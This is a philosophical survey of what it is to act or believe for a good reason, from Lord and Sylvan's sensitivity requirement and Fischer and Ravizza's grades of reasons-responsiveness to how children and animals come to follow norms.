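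Lord and Sylvan use Sam's case against what they call the Composite View, on which believing for a good reason is just believing for a reason that is also good, even if these two facts are unrelated. They compare Sam to someone who hallucinates a house fire when the house really is on fire. The hallucinator's experience matches the facts, but he does not see the fire. They argue that if someone bases a belief on one thing rather than another, the belief must be sensitive to some difference between them. A good reason, unlike a consideration that merely moves someone, supports the belief. So a person who believes for a good reason must be sensitive to that support, and Sam is not.

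On Lord's 2013 account, Sam would believe for a good reason if he were disposed to give up the belief when the car stopped being a reason for it, as it would on a Wednesday. He would also need to notice when stronger evidence outweighs the evidence from the car. If Terry's secretary tells him that Terry is at home sick, he should change his mind, even if the car still counts slightly in favour of the bus.

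But a person can pass these tests with outside help. Suppose a friend is ready to correct Sam every Wednesday. Sam would then give up the belief whenever the car stopped being evidence, although his own reasoning would be as bad as before. He would resemble the doctor whose colleague steers her to the right diagnosis whatever reasons she uses. Lord and Sylvan avoid this difficulty by identifying sensitivity with a competence in the thinker. What Sam would do on a Wednesday is evidence about his competence but does not constitute it. Lord's later condition of knowing how to use a fact as a reason also refers to a competence.

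A competence is, roughly, a disposition to succeed in some range of cases. A tennis player who aims at the line and hits it exercises a competence, while a player whose ball bounces off the frame of her racket and lands on the line does not. The unnerved climber is like the second player. He may know how to use a danger as a reason to let go, but he isn't using that knowledge when his nerves loosen his grip. Sam does exercise a settled way of reasoning, but it is a bad one.

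Jewell thinks that dispositions are the wrong starting point because they cannot account for mistakes. A person can believe something for a terrible reason, but a vase that is disposed to shatter cannot shatter incorrectly. He proposes that believing for a reason means exercising a capacity whose function is to be sensitive to good reasons, and that this capacity, like a heart, can perform its function badly. On his account, even the woman who trusts her dream about the raffle exercises it, so sensitivity to reasons would be involved in believing for bad reasons as well as good ones. Jewell has to explain where the function comes from, since evolution might have shaped our capacities for survival and not for truth. He answers that a capacity can have a cognitive function as well as a biological one.

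### Taking one thing to support another

If sensitivity is a competence, a person might have it without any view of what supports what. But in "What is inference?" (2014), Paul Boghossian held that a person who infers something judges it because they take their premises to support it. Philosophers call this the taking condition. It explains what is missing when a bizarre association leads the thief to climb the fence, since he never took the need to get over it as a reason to climb.

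The simplest account of taking is that it is a further belief. A doctor who infers from a swab result that her patient has streptococcus would also believe that the result supports the diagnosis. Lewis Carroll's dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895) suggests why this cannot be the whole story. The Tortoise accepts two premises about a triangle but declines to accept the conclusion:

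- **A:** Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- **B:** The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- **Z:** The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept a further statement, C, that if A and B are true, then Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still doesn't accept Z. He points out that he would also have to accept D, that if A, B and C are true, then Z must be true. He accepts D as well, and Achilles needs yet another premise. However many premises the Tortoise accepts, he never draws the conclusion.

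A thinker cannot treat every rule of inference as another premise, because at some point she has to move from her premises to the conclusion. If the doctor needs to believe that the swab result supports the diagnosis before she can use it, she presumably also needs a belief about how that belief supports the diagnosis, and so on. A defender of the simple account could say that the extra belief is not a premise and merely causes her to draw the conclusion. But then it might cause this in a deviant way, perhaps by making her so anxious that she blurts out the first diagnosis that comes to mind.

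The usual reply is that taking is not a further belief. Broome says that a reasoner endorses the step from premises to conclusion, meaning that it seems right to her, though she would accept correction if it stopped seeming right when she checked it. Kauppinen describes a positive attitude towards drawing the conclusion, given the premises, and a negative attitude towards not drawing it. Sylvan (2015), in *What Apparent Reasons Appear to Be*, writes of being competently attracted to treating a fact like a reason.

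A cook who tastes a bland soup and reaches for the salt may take the blandness as a reason in this way. If someone asks why she is adding salt, she says the soup is bland. If she hears that a guest must avoid salt, she puts it back. She need not have thought about what the blandness supports. Philosophers who want to include small children prefer an account like this, because a child can believe or act for a reason before she has the concept of a reason. The account also makes the taking condition much weaker than it first appears, and brings it close to the competence that Lord and Sylvan describe.

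### Huckleberry Finn

Unlike the cook, who does not think her reason is a bad one, Huckleberry Finn seems to act for good reasons while judging that he should not. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck believes helping Jim escape is stealing from the woman who owns him, and he sets off in a canoe to turn him in. As he leaves, Jim calls him the best friend he has ever had. Two armed men looking for runaway slaves then ask Huck whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck says he is white, and afterwards reproaches himself for being too weak to do what he thinks is right.

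Jonathan Bennett (1974) read Huck's refusal to betray Jim as a victory of sympathy over a bad morality. Nomy Arpaly goes further in "Moral Worth" (2002) and *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). On her reading, Huck has spent so long listening to Jim's hopes and fears that he has come to see him as a person like himself. Huck has never put this into words, but it is why he cannot bring himself to betray Jim. Since Jim's humanity is what makes helping him right, Huck does the right thing for the right reasons and deserves credit for it. Kant's shopkeeper, by contrast, may know that honesty is right and still deserve no credit for being honest.

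If Arpaly is right, a person can respond to reasons without believing that those reasons settle what he ought to do, or even that they count in favour of what he does. But Huck may still satisfy the weak form of the taking condition. When he faces the armed men, Jim's trust might strike him as calling for the lie, even though he would later describe this as weakness. So the case is a problem for the view that taking is a belief about reasons, but less of a problem for the view that it is an attraction or a competence.

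Someone might object that Huck is more like Warren Quinn's man with an urge to turn on radios, and that Jim's words simply stop him. Whether this is right depends on what Huck's reluctance is sensitive to. He did right by luck if he would have protected anyone who flattered him, or if the guns merely frightened him into lying. But if he would not have been reluctant to betray a man who was hunting Jim, his response depended on something morally relevant. Readers may disagree about which is true of Twain's character, but Arpaly's argument requires only that a boy like the one she describes is possible.

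Her claim about credit is more open to dispute. In "Accidentally Doing the Right Thing" (2020), Zoë Johnson King argued that people who are moved by the features that make an act right, without knowing that they do, do the right thing by accident. She thinks that moral worth requires deliberately doing what is right. By contrast, in *The Importance of Being in a Position to Know* (2019), Schroeder describes what Lord calls creditworthiness as doing what is right for the right reasons, which Huck does on Arpaly's reading. Even if moral worth requires Huck to know that he is doing right, he can act on the reasons for helping Jim without that knowledge.

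### Rules or reasons

Neither Huck nor the cook reasons explicitly. When people do, they may be following rules rather than responding to reasons, a contrast Kauppinen draws. On Broome's account, reasoning is a mental operation guided by a rule. For example, someone at an aquarium sees dolphins come up for air and remembers that if dolphins breathe air, they are mammals. She says to herself that they breathe air, so they are mammals, and the step seems right to her. Under a similar rule for means and ends, if she intends to achieve something and believes that a certain means is necessary for it and that taking that means is up to her, she may derive an intention to take it.

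Kauppinen objects that adding a premise can make good practical reasoning bad. Suppose someone intends to get his uncle's money and believes that he can get it only by killing his uncle. Broome's rule permits him to form an intention to kill. If he also believes that killing for money is never permissible, he should give up his plan to get the money. But he still has the intention and belief that the rule applies to, so the rule either permits him to intend the killing or gives him no guidance. One could add another rule for this case, but nobody could learn a separate rule for every combination of considerations.

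Kauppinen thinks that practical reasoning is more like watching a gauge. A writer receives an advance for a book and thinks of buying a guitar, which moves the gauge towards the guitar. Then she remembers that her family is growing and needs a bigger car. She can't afford both, and the car matters more, so she decides to buy it. Each consideration moves the gauge, and a new one can always move it back. She has reasoned well if what she considered really does favour buying the car, supposing that her beliefs about the situation are true and that she has sufficient reason for any intentions she starts from.

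Broome could reply that his rules only permit conclusions, and that the nephew must give up his plan to meet other requirements of rationality. Kauppinen considers the debate open. But Sam's mistake suggests that being guided by a rule is not enough for a sound justification. Sam follows a rule that may keep seeming right to him however often he checks it. To believe for a good reason, he would need a rule that leads him from the car to the bus only when the car is evidence for it.

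### How little sensitivity is enough

The strongest evidence that acting on a sound justification requires some sensitivity to reasons comes from the cases of Sam and Geri. They act or believe for good reasons, but they don't respond to the difference between a good reason and a bad one. Davidson's climber is weaker evidence because it shows only that a reason has to cause an action in the right way, and a bad reason might do that too. The taking condition is also weaker evidence because it concerns what reasoning is, and people can act for good reasons without reasoning.

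There are two ways to resist this conclusion. One is to insist that acting on a sound justification means only being moved by a consideration that is in fact a good reason. Lord and Sylvan reply that even if people use the words that way, Sam has missed a further achievement, and whether his belief is justified depends on that achievement. The other way is to add a condition to the Composite View. Joe Cunningham suggests that the believer must not rely on an incorrect rule of inference, and Blake-Turner notes that one could also exclude false beliefs like Geri's. He compares such additions to attempts to repair the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, which have kept running into new cases of luck. Even if Cunningham's repair works, sensitivity is still needed in practice, because someone who follows a correct rule in thinking about Terry's car will draw a different conclusion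 when she learns that it is Wednesday.

The sensitivity can be very modest. It has to concern the reason in question, so the shopkeeper's alertness to his profits doesn't help him act on the child's claim to fair treatment. But it need not extend to everything else, and the range of circumstances it must cover is a matter of degree. It also doesn't require a belief about what supports what, or a judgment about what one ought to do. A small child who sees her father pick up his keys may run for her shoes because she expects an outing. If he starts picking up his keys every evening just to lock the door, and she soon stops running for her shoes in the evenings, she has the beginnings of the sensitivity that Sam lacks.

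## How sensitive to reasons must an agent be?

The small child who stops running for her shoes is sensitive to one reason in one kind of situation. People usually expect more than that before they hold someone responsible for what she does. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza tried to say how much more. They were writing about moral responsibility, but the grades of sensitivity to reasons they distinguished are also useful for thinking about rationality.

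### Varying the reasons

Suppose Nina thinks it over and buys a concert ticket for $50. Fischer and Ravizza would hold fixed the process that led her to buy it, which they call the mechanism, and imagine it operating when the reasons are different. For example, the ticket might cost far more, or she might have promised to be somewhere else that evening. If she would still buy it no matter what reasons she had against it, the mechanism is not sensitive to reasons.

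Fischer and Ravizza examine the mechanism behind an action, not the whole person, because of a type of case that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. A man commits a murder for his own reasons. A neuroscientist was ready to make him do it if he wavered, but he never did. He could not have avoided the murder, yet he seems just as responsible as a murderer whom nobody was watching. So they ignore the neuroscientist and ask what the man's own deliberation would have led to if he had had stronger reasons not to kill.

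An agent can fail in receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, or in reactivity, the capacity to choose and act in line with the reasons she recognises. The grades of sensitivity combine these two capacities. A sufficient reason to do otherwise is one strong enough to justify acting differently.

- A mechanism is strongly responsive if, whenever it operated and there was sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent would recognise the reason and do otherwise because of it.
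- It is weakly responsive if there is at least one possible situation in which this would happen.
- It is moderately responsive if the agent would recognise sufficient reasons, some of them moral, in an understandable pattern, and would act on at least one sufficient reason in some possible situation.

*Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, a paper on Fischer and Ravizza's theory, uses two shoplifters to explain why they settled on moderate responsiveness. The first knows that stealing is wrong and could resist the temptation, but steals anyway. He is surely responsible for the theft, even though he is not strongly responsive. The second would stop only if a moody teenager happened to be reading the novel *Ham on Rye* in the café next door. He is weakly responsive, but that hardly shows that he controls what he does.

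Adding more situations of this sort would not help. Michael McKenna imagines someone who thinks the only reason to help a man is that he is wearing a Yankees cap. Her outlook would be no less perverse if she also counted singing a Beatles song or smelling of garlic as reasons. She lacks a grasp of how reasons fit together. *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini 2008) describes a person who sees that $5 million is too much to pay for a concert ticket but would not see that $6 million is too much. To test for an understandable pattern, Fischer and Ravizza imagine an interviewer who asks the agent about real and hypothetical cases. The interviewer must be able to make sense of the agent's answers, given her values and beliefs, and the answers must have some basis in reality.

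### Ten situations

Suppose Nina has $150 to spare this month and the ticket costs $50 unless the table gives another price. In each of these situations, she has sufficient reason not to buy it.

| Situation | Does she recognise the reason? | Does she refrain because of it? |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket costs $200 | No | No |
| The ticket costs $400 | Yes | No |
| The ticket costs $800 | Yes | No |
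| The ticket costs $2,000 | Yes | Yes |
| She needs the money for this week's rent | Yes | No |
| She has promised to look after her sister's children that evening | Yes | Yes |
| The only money she has belongs to a friend | Yes | Yes |
| Her father is having an operation that evening | Yes | Yes |
| The ticket is a forgery | Yes | Yes |
| She owes the money to a colleague who is short of cash | No | No |

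Nina recognises eight of the ten reasons and acts on five. Her recognition forms an intelligible pattern, because if she considers a price too high, she considers every higher price too high as well. An interviewer could also understand her two lapses if she tends to overlook small overspends and old debts. Some of the reasons she recognises are moral. She is therefore moderately responsive, but not strongly responsive, since she misses two reasons and doesn't act on three that she recognises.

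Other buyers might do better or worse in the same situations.

| Buyer | Reasons recognised | Reasons acted on | Intelligible pattern? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A careful buyer | 10 | 10 | Yes | Strong, if she would do as well in every other situation |
| Nina | 8 | 5 | Yes | Moderate |
| A devoted fan | 8 | 1 | Yes | Moderate |
| An erratic buyer | 6 | 3 | No | Weak |
| A compulsive buyer | 8 | 0 | Yes | None, unless some other situation would stop her |

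The erratic buyer acts on more reasons than the fan but gets a lower grade, because she might refuse to pay $400 but agree to pay $800. The fan gets the same grade as Nina, though the fan hardly ever acts on the reasons she recognises. Fischer and Ravizza set a much stricter standard for receptivity than for reactivity, and many of their critics have objected to this.

### The man who would leave only for a fire

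Alfred Mele described a man, Fred, who is so afraid of leaving his house that he has not gone out for ten years. He misses his daughter's wedding. If the house had been on fire that day, he would have left, because he fears fire even more, and he would have gone to the wedding. He would therefore act on a sufficient reason to go out in at least one situation, so on Fischer and Ravizza's account he seems to be responsible for staying at home.

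Fischer and Ravizza accept this result. They hold that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any such reason. In *Replies* (2000), they add that Fred can be responsible for missing the wedding without deserving blame for it. His fear is strong but not irresistible, so he differs from a man whose brain someone else controls. They suggest that the extreme incentive he would need might help explain why we should not blame him.

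This reply distinguishes Fred from the man with the controlled brain, but it does not show that Fred could have left for the wedding. A man who jumps a high fence to escape a bull may be unable to jump it to win a bet. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) also challenges the claim, arguing from psychopathy that reactivity depends on at least two separate systems. If so, reacting to one sort of reason does not guarantee the ability to react to another.

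McKenna proposes that the agent must react in more than one situation, though in fewer than receptivity requires. He reports Mele's remark that it is hard to say how many. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, avoid choosing a number by treating responsibility as a matter of degree. In their example, Marcia and Thomas have each promised to collect you from the airport, and neither turns up. Marcia was depressed and having trouble getting off the couch, while Thomas wanted to watch a film he had already seen many times. Either would have got up for a million dollars or a fire. But Thomas would also have got up if the film had been a little duller, whereas Marcia would have done so only if things had been very different. Coates and Swenson conclude that she is less reactive and so less to blame. By their measure, Fred would be barely reactive.

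They also treat receptivity as a matter of degree. Suppose a 14-year-old and a 37-year-old each rob a shop, and each would have refrained if they had noticed a security camera. The teenager is less to blame, partly because she does not yet appreciate moral reasons as fully as an adult does.

### Blind spots

An agent can recognise an intelligible pattern of reasons and still be unable to recognise the one that bears on what he is doing. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. He can see that anyone else's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he cannot see this about yours. He recognises plenty of reasons and often acts on them, so he seems to be moderately responsive. Yet it is hard to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not recognise. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that his pattern is too strange to count as moderate responsiveness. But then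 he would not be responsible for slapping someone else, say Jessica, even though he knows that her pain matters.

Todd and Tognazzini find it plausible that anyone who recognises one reason of a certain kind can recognise them all, but they point out that Tony might be blind to everyone's pain while recognising every other kind of reason. They suggest also requiring that the agent be able to recognise the reason she actually faces. This fits the cases of Sam and the shopkeeper, which showed that acting on a sound justification requires sensitivity to the reason in question.

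The imaginary interview may also make people seem more receptive to reasons than they are. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* discusses experiments on autism in which participants answered questions about what would have happened if some event had not occurred, and took a test that required them to work out, without being told, that a character had a false belief. Among those who answered the counterfactual questions correctly, 44% of the autistic participants passed the false-belief test, compared with 76% of the others. In a later study, autistic children did better when the experimenters stated the false belief. The paper infers that the difficulty lies in imagining an unstated situation, and argues that some autistic people might pass Fischer and Ravizza's test without being responsible for everything they do. A false-belief test is only indirect evidence about moral responsibility,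 but the worry about the interview applies to anyone, because a person may see a reason when an interviewer mentions it and yet never think of it by herself.

### What counts as the same mechanism

To apply any of these tests, we must be able to tell when the same mechanism is operating. Marcia will pass too easily if her mechanism is deliberation in general, since that includes her deliberation on days when she is well, but she can never pass if it is deliberation that ends with her staying on the couch. Coates and Swenson choose her depressed practical reasoning, which seems sensible, but Fischer and Ravizza give no general rule that would select it.

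Fred's case depends on the same choice. If the fire sets off a panic that bypasses his usual thinking, then a different mechanism gets him out of the house, and we can't infer from his escape whether he is able to leave for a wedding. McKenna has suggested that the right description depends on how morally competent people interpret one another's actions. That might settle many cases, but it risks relying on the judgments about responsibility that the theory is supposed to explain.

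### Evidence of a capacity

A different objection is that the grades describe only what would happen in other situations, whereas responsibility should depend on what actually happened. Yishai Cohen argues for this with a time travel story, which Cyr and Tognazzini retell in *What Time Travel Teaches Us About Moral Responsibility*. Zoe lives in a world where people can kill by willing a death, and the victim can survive by willing the attempt to fail. She travels back twenty years and tries to kill her younger self, who blocks the attempt. The younger Zoe could not have let this attempt succeed, because then there would have been no older Zoe to make it. If a stranger had attacked her instead, she could have let herself die. Her mind is the same in both cases, so it would be odd if she were sensitive to reasons in only one of them.

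Cyr and Tognazzini answer that the younger Zoe's way of deciding could still lead her to give up her life in other circumstances, for example to save her community in a war. They also argue that imagined situations are only evidence that she has a capacity and do not make it true that she has it. Fischer (2006) likewise holds, in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, that other possible situations matter only because they help specify the dispositions of the process that actually occurred. We can learn that a vase is fragile by considering what would happen if it fell, but it is fragile because of how it is made.

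This reply seems right, and it explains why a perfect score could mislead, as it would for Sam with his friend's help on Wednesdays. Carolina Sartorio goes further in *Replies to critics* (2018). She bases freedom entirely on actual causes, but she counts absences of reasons as causes. On a view like hers, one cause of Nina's purchase might be that Nina had made no promise for that evening.

### Do people meet the standard?

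Some psychologists have concluded that people often do not know why they act. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When an interviewer asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it had made any difference.

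Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, they then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but three times they used sleight of hand to hand over the other one. Participants noticed only about 13% of these switches at the time, and no more than 26% even counting those they claimed afterwards to have noticed. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness". Participants who missed a switch usually gave reasons, and some of these could not have been their original ones. For example, one man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had chosen wore none.

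Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave 160 people a survey of moral opinions and secretly reversed two of the statements after people had rated them. When asked to discuss their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first said.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson often measured an influence by comparing groups, so a participant who had seen only one version of the task could not know what difference it made. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the face experiment, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants describe in detail how they had chosen. With this help, participants detected 80% of the switches. So people may be able to tell how they made a choice, but often don't pay attention to it.

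People can also be wrong about their reasons and still have acted for reasons. The stockings were identical, so there was no reason to prefer one pair, and position only broke a tie. Testing whether the shoppers were sensitive to reasons would require varying the reasons, for instance by tearing a hole in the pair on the right. Presumably most would then have chosen another pair. The moral survey is more troubling, because people defended the opposite of their original opinion though nobody had given them a reason to change their minds. Some may not have held the original opinion firmly.

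In *Acting for Reasons* (2024), the philosopher Emma Borg argues that people mostly act for reasons. She explains in Mölder's interview *We Are Reasons-Responsive Creatures* (2025) that adults typically act for the reasons they have, though she does not claim that they always respond to reasons, or always respond properly. She borrows an example from Jerry Fodor. Someone phones to invite her to lecture, she says she will be on the three o'clock flight next Thursday, and they both turn up at the airport. Each has predicted the other's actions from a few words. Borg thinks the best explanation is that people act on their beliefs and desires and understand one another as doing so. Habit alone would not explain it, since the two have never made this arrangement before.

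Borg also responds to the claim that mental shortcuts, or heuristics, show people to be irrational. She agrees that a heuristic is irrational if it is a habit that takes no account of reasons. But a heuristic may instead be a rule of thumb for making a good enough decision from limited evidence, and using such a rule can be a way of responding to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza's method can help distinguish the two. Suppose a shopper always buys the brand of milk she knows. If she would stop on hearing that the dairy had recalled it, her rule is sensitive to at least some reasons.

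Most adults are probably moderately responsive to reasons, since moderate responsiveness allows many mistakes. But the experiments show that people fall short of strong responsiveness. They are another reason to be careful with the imaginary interview, because people may not cite the reasons they acted on when asked.

### The threshold for rationality

Moderate responsiveness is not enough to make someone rational, because Nina has it and is still irrational if she buys an $800 ticket while recognising that she has sufficient reason not to. Schmidt distinguishes the capacity to respond to reasons from responding to them correctly. The grades of responsiveness measure the capacity, so they are better suited to deciding whether standards of rationality apply to an agent. Schmidt quotes Kiesewetter's view that someone deserves criticism as irrational only if she can modify her attitudes in the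 light of reflection. Nina can do this, so the standards apply to her, but they don't apply to a toaster, which can't.

The threshold for being open to such criticism differs from the one for moral responsibility in two ways. It need not require sensitivity to moral reasons, because someone blind to them could still weigh evidence about the weather well or badly. It should also require more reactivity than Fischer and Ravizza do. If only a fire could move Fred, it makes little sense to criticise him for failing to respond to the wedding invitation, even if his fear is irrational in the way a phobia is.

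Being rational on a particular occasion requires more than the capacity to respond to reasons. On the view that rationality includes responding to reasons, Nina must respond correctly to the reasons she possesses at the time, and the fact that she would have done so in nine other situations does not make up for a failure. Being perfectly rational would mean responding correctly every time, which resembles strong responsiveness but covers only possessed reasons. Nobody is perfectly rational, and most people fall somewhere between Nina and the careful buyer. Broome could accept all these grades of responsiveness and still deny that they measure rationality, because on his view Nina's mistake with the $800 ticket is failing to intend what she believes she ought to do.

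## How do children and animals come to be guided by reasons and norms?

Most adults respond to reasons well enough that others can fairly criticise them when they fail, but nobody is born with this ability. Wilfrid Sellars, and later John McDowell and Robert Brandom, held that children acquire it through induction into norms, in which other people bring them up to be guided by standards of correctness. If they are right, an animal without such an upbringing cannot respond to reasons in the full sense. Other philosophers think animals respond to reasons in simpler ways, and psychologists have tested young children and chimpanzees.

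The experiments measure different abilities. A dog that runs to the door when it hears keys is sensitive to evidence that someone is going out. Grasping a reason as a reason is more demanding, because it means treating the sound as support for a belief and recognising that it might turn out not to support it. Enforcing a shared norm means objecting when someone else breaks it. The dog may have the first ability without either of the others.

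### Training by people who know the rule

Sellars started from a puzzle about learning a first language. Using the word "red" correctly seems to require following a rule, and following a rule seems to require understanding it. But understanding the rule requires language, so a child would need a language before she could learn her first word.

Wilfrid Sellars argued in "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954) that a creature's behaviour can occur because of a pattern the creature does not have in mind. Honeybees, for example, dance in a way that directs other bees to flowers. No bee intends the pattern, but the turns fit together because bees that danced this way found more food and left more descendants. Trainers shape a child's behaviour as natural selection shaped the bees', for example when a father teaches his daughter the word "red".

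1. He knows that people ought to call red things red. Sellars called this an "ought-to-be", a rule about how things should be. A clock ought to chime on the hour, though a clock cannot obey anything.
2. The rule gives the father something to do, just as a late chime gives the clock's owner a reason to repair it. He smiles when his daughter calls a tomato red and corrects her when she calls a lemon red.
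3. Her speech begins to conform to the rule. She doesn't know the rule, but it helps to explain what she says, because he trained her in accordance with it.
4. He corrects other steps too. She learns to go from "it's red" to "it's coloured" but not to "it's green", and from "I'll pick it up now" to picking it up.
5. She learns to talk about talking. She can tell her little brother that he used the wrong word, correct herself and train somebody else. Now she follows the rule.

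According to a paper by Jim O'Shea in *Proceedings of the Graduate Philosophy Conference on Normativity* (Achourioti, Andrade and Staudacher 2009), Sellars thought that the daughter's word belongs to both the causal order and the space of reasons. A scientist could describe it, without using the word "ought", as a noise that red things cause someone with her history to make. But she can also be right or wrong in saying it, and can use what she says to justify something else. Sellars hoped that science could in principle explain how people come to live by norms, even though no description of what people do can replace a statement of what they ought to do.

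The last of the five steps is the hardest to explain. If the daughter's use of "red" was only a trained habit, her use of "wrong" might be one too. A follower of Sellars can answer that the new habit changes how the old one works. A girl who hears herself call a lemon red stops and says "yellow", while a thermostat that switches on too late does not correct itself. She has begun to hold herself to the standard her father used to hold her to. This suggests that children move gradually from conforming to rules to following them.

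### A second nature

In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell called the result of such an upbringing a second nature. He took the idea from Aristotle, who thought people acquire a good character by practice until it comes naturally. A toddler pulls the cat's tail, and her mother holds her hand back and tells her that it hurts. Years later the girl sees the cat's pain as a reason to leave it alone, and nobody has to stop her. McDowell thinks the pain was a reason all along and her upbringing taught her to recognize it. Unlike Sellars, he sees no need to explain the space of reasons in terms that leave out reasons, because acquiring a second nature is already part of human nature.

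In a later paper, McDowell allows that an animal fleeing from danger responds to something that is a reason to flee. But he thinks only rational animals respond to reasons "as such", because only they can step back and ask whether the danger is great enough to justify running away.

Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025), in *Nonverbal Rationality?*, describe a problem for the view that rationality requires being able to say why one believes something. On this view, children become rational at about five to seven years old. Younger children then seem to have a different kind of mind from the one they will grow into, and it is hard to explain how the first turns into the second. McDowell describes the change as a matter of upbringing but says little about how it happens.

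### Keeping score

Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) gave a more detailed account of what the child learns to do. It considers a parrot trained to say "that's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as a person, but Brandom argued that it lacks the concept of red, because it doesn't treat "that's red" as a reason to say "that's coloured" or as ruling out "that's green".

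A speaker who makes a claim commits herself to accepting what follows from it and to defending it if someone challenges it. She is entitled to the claim if she can justify it, or if nobody has given her a reason to justify it. Brandom thought that people understand one another by keeping track of these commitments and entitlements, much as players keep score in a game.

Suppose Rosa and her brother Leo need milk and are looking at a shop across the street. Rosa says it is open. Leo asks how she knows, and she says the lights are on. Leo, who used to work there, tells her that the owner leaves the lights on all night. The table shows how Leo scores Rosa.

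| After | Rosa is committed to | Is she entitled to say that the shop is open? |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa's claim | The shop is open, and they can buy milk there | Yes, by default |
| Leo's question | No change | Only if she can give a reason |
| Rosa's answer | The lights are on, as well | Yes, since shops with their lights on are usually open |
| Leo's information | No change | No |

Because the shop sells milk, Rosa's claim that it is open commits her to the claim that they can buy milk there, even if she hasn't thought about it. After Leo's objection, she is still entitled to say that the lights are on, but this no longer entitles her to say that the shop is open. She can withdraw that claim or find another reason for it, such as seeing a customer come out with a full bag. Leo has challenged only her reason for thinking the shop is open, and has not said that it is shut. If Rosa doubts what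 he says about the owner, she will keep a different score from his and still count herself entitled to her claim.

On this account, grasping a reason as a reason means being able to take part in exchanges like this one, so it requires a language and other speakers. Rosa could later go through the same steps alone by asking herself what Leo would ask. The account explains well what Rosa can do that the parrot can't. It is less convincing as proof that creatures without language have no grasp of reasons, because it defines that grasp in terms of what speakers do.

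### The thought that one ought

In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, Christine Korsgaard (2010) distinguishes humans from other animals by a different ability, normative self-government, which is the capacity to be moved to do something by the thought that one ought to do it. Some biologists have found the beginnings of morality in apes that help and console one another. Mihailov, summarising her argument, says that such accounts define morality by its typical results, such as sharing and cooperation. Korsgaard replies that they leave out the form of moral motivation. A chimpanzee may share its food because it is fond of the other animal, while a person may share hers with someone she dislikes because she thinks she owes it to him. Korsgaard believes that other animals lack that second motive.

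In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard traced the difference between humans and other animals to self-consciousness. A person who feels an urge to run away can notice the urge and ask whether it is a reason to run. Once she has asked, the urge alone does not settle the matter, so she needs a principle for deciding. Nozick also thought that guidance by norms requires self-consciousness.

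Korsgaard claims that only humans have normative self-government, the capacity to be moved by the thought that they ought to do something. This is hard to test, because an animal acting from affection or fear can behave exactly like a person acting from duty. But it may be possible to act for good reasons without being moved by that thought. If Nomy Arpaly is right about Huckleberry Finn, Huck protects Jim for good reasons even though he thinks he ought to turn Jim in. So even if Korsgaard is right, animals may still act for reasons.

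### Reasons without speech

Mark Okrent looks to living things for the origin of norms. Unlike a thermostat, an organism has to keep itself alive, so what it does can go well or badly for the organism itself. A plant whose roots grow away from water is doing badly even if nobody sees it.

Responding to a norm takes more than being subject to one, and Okrent finds a simple form of this responsiveness in associative learning. Suppose a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food. It keeps pressing because pressing has worked, and if the food stops coming, it presses less and tries something else. So whether the rat keeps pressing depends partly on whether pressing serves its ends. This makes the rat sensitive to an instrumental norm without language or a teacher. Okrent treats the norms of human practices, such as the right way to use a carpenter's tools, as a later development that depends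 on social life. A follower of Sellars could accept all this and add that the rat stops doing what fails without any idea that it has made a mistake.

Susan Hurley argued in "Animal Action in the Space of Reasons" (2003) that animals can act for reasons of their own in limited settings, which she called islands of practical rationality. One of her examples comes from experiments by Sarah Boysen and Gary Berntson. A chimpanzee pointed to one of two dishes holding different numbers of sweets. The experimenter gave that dish to another chimpanzee, and the first chimpanzee got the remaining dish. The chimpanzees so had good reason to point to the smaller number, but they kept pointing to the larger. When the experimenters replaced the sweets with numerals the chimpanzees already knew, the chimpanzees pointed to the smaller number and got the larger reward.

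The chimpanzees could use the reason with numerals but not with sweets in front of them. Hurley thought that an agent can have a reason for what she does and be unable to carry it over to other situations. People fail in this way too. A dieter may plan her meals sensibly from a list and then eat the whole cake when it is on the table. Someone who thinks that reasons must be general would say that the chimpanzees had no reason, only a trick that worked with numerals. Hurley's argument relaxes that requirement but leaves open whether a chimpanzee has any thought about why it should point to the smaller number.

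### Children who correct a puppet

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) tested whether very young children understand that there is a right way to play a game. A child who copies an adult may have learned only what people usually do. If she protests when somebody else plays differently, it is more likely that she thinks the game should be played a certain way.

The first study involved 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds. In one task, an adult showed the child two ways of getting a block into a gutter at the end of a board, either pushing it with a wooden bat or tilting the board so that it slid down. In the game condition, the adult called pushing "daxing", a made-up word, and treated tilting as a mistake. In the control condition, she presented both as equally good. A puppet called Max then tilted the board. In the game condition he had just said he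 was going to dax, so tilting was a mistake, while in the control condition he had said only that he would show the child something.

The researchers separated protests in normative language, such as "It does not go like this!", from commands such as "Take the stick!", which might express only what the child wanted. Three-year-olds used normative language significantly more often when Max had made a mistake. The difference was not significant among two-year-olds. When the researchers also counted commands, both age groups protested more in the game condition.

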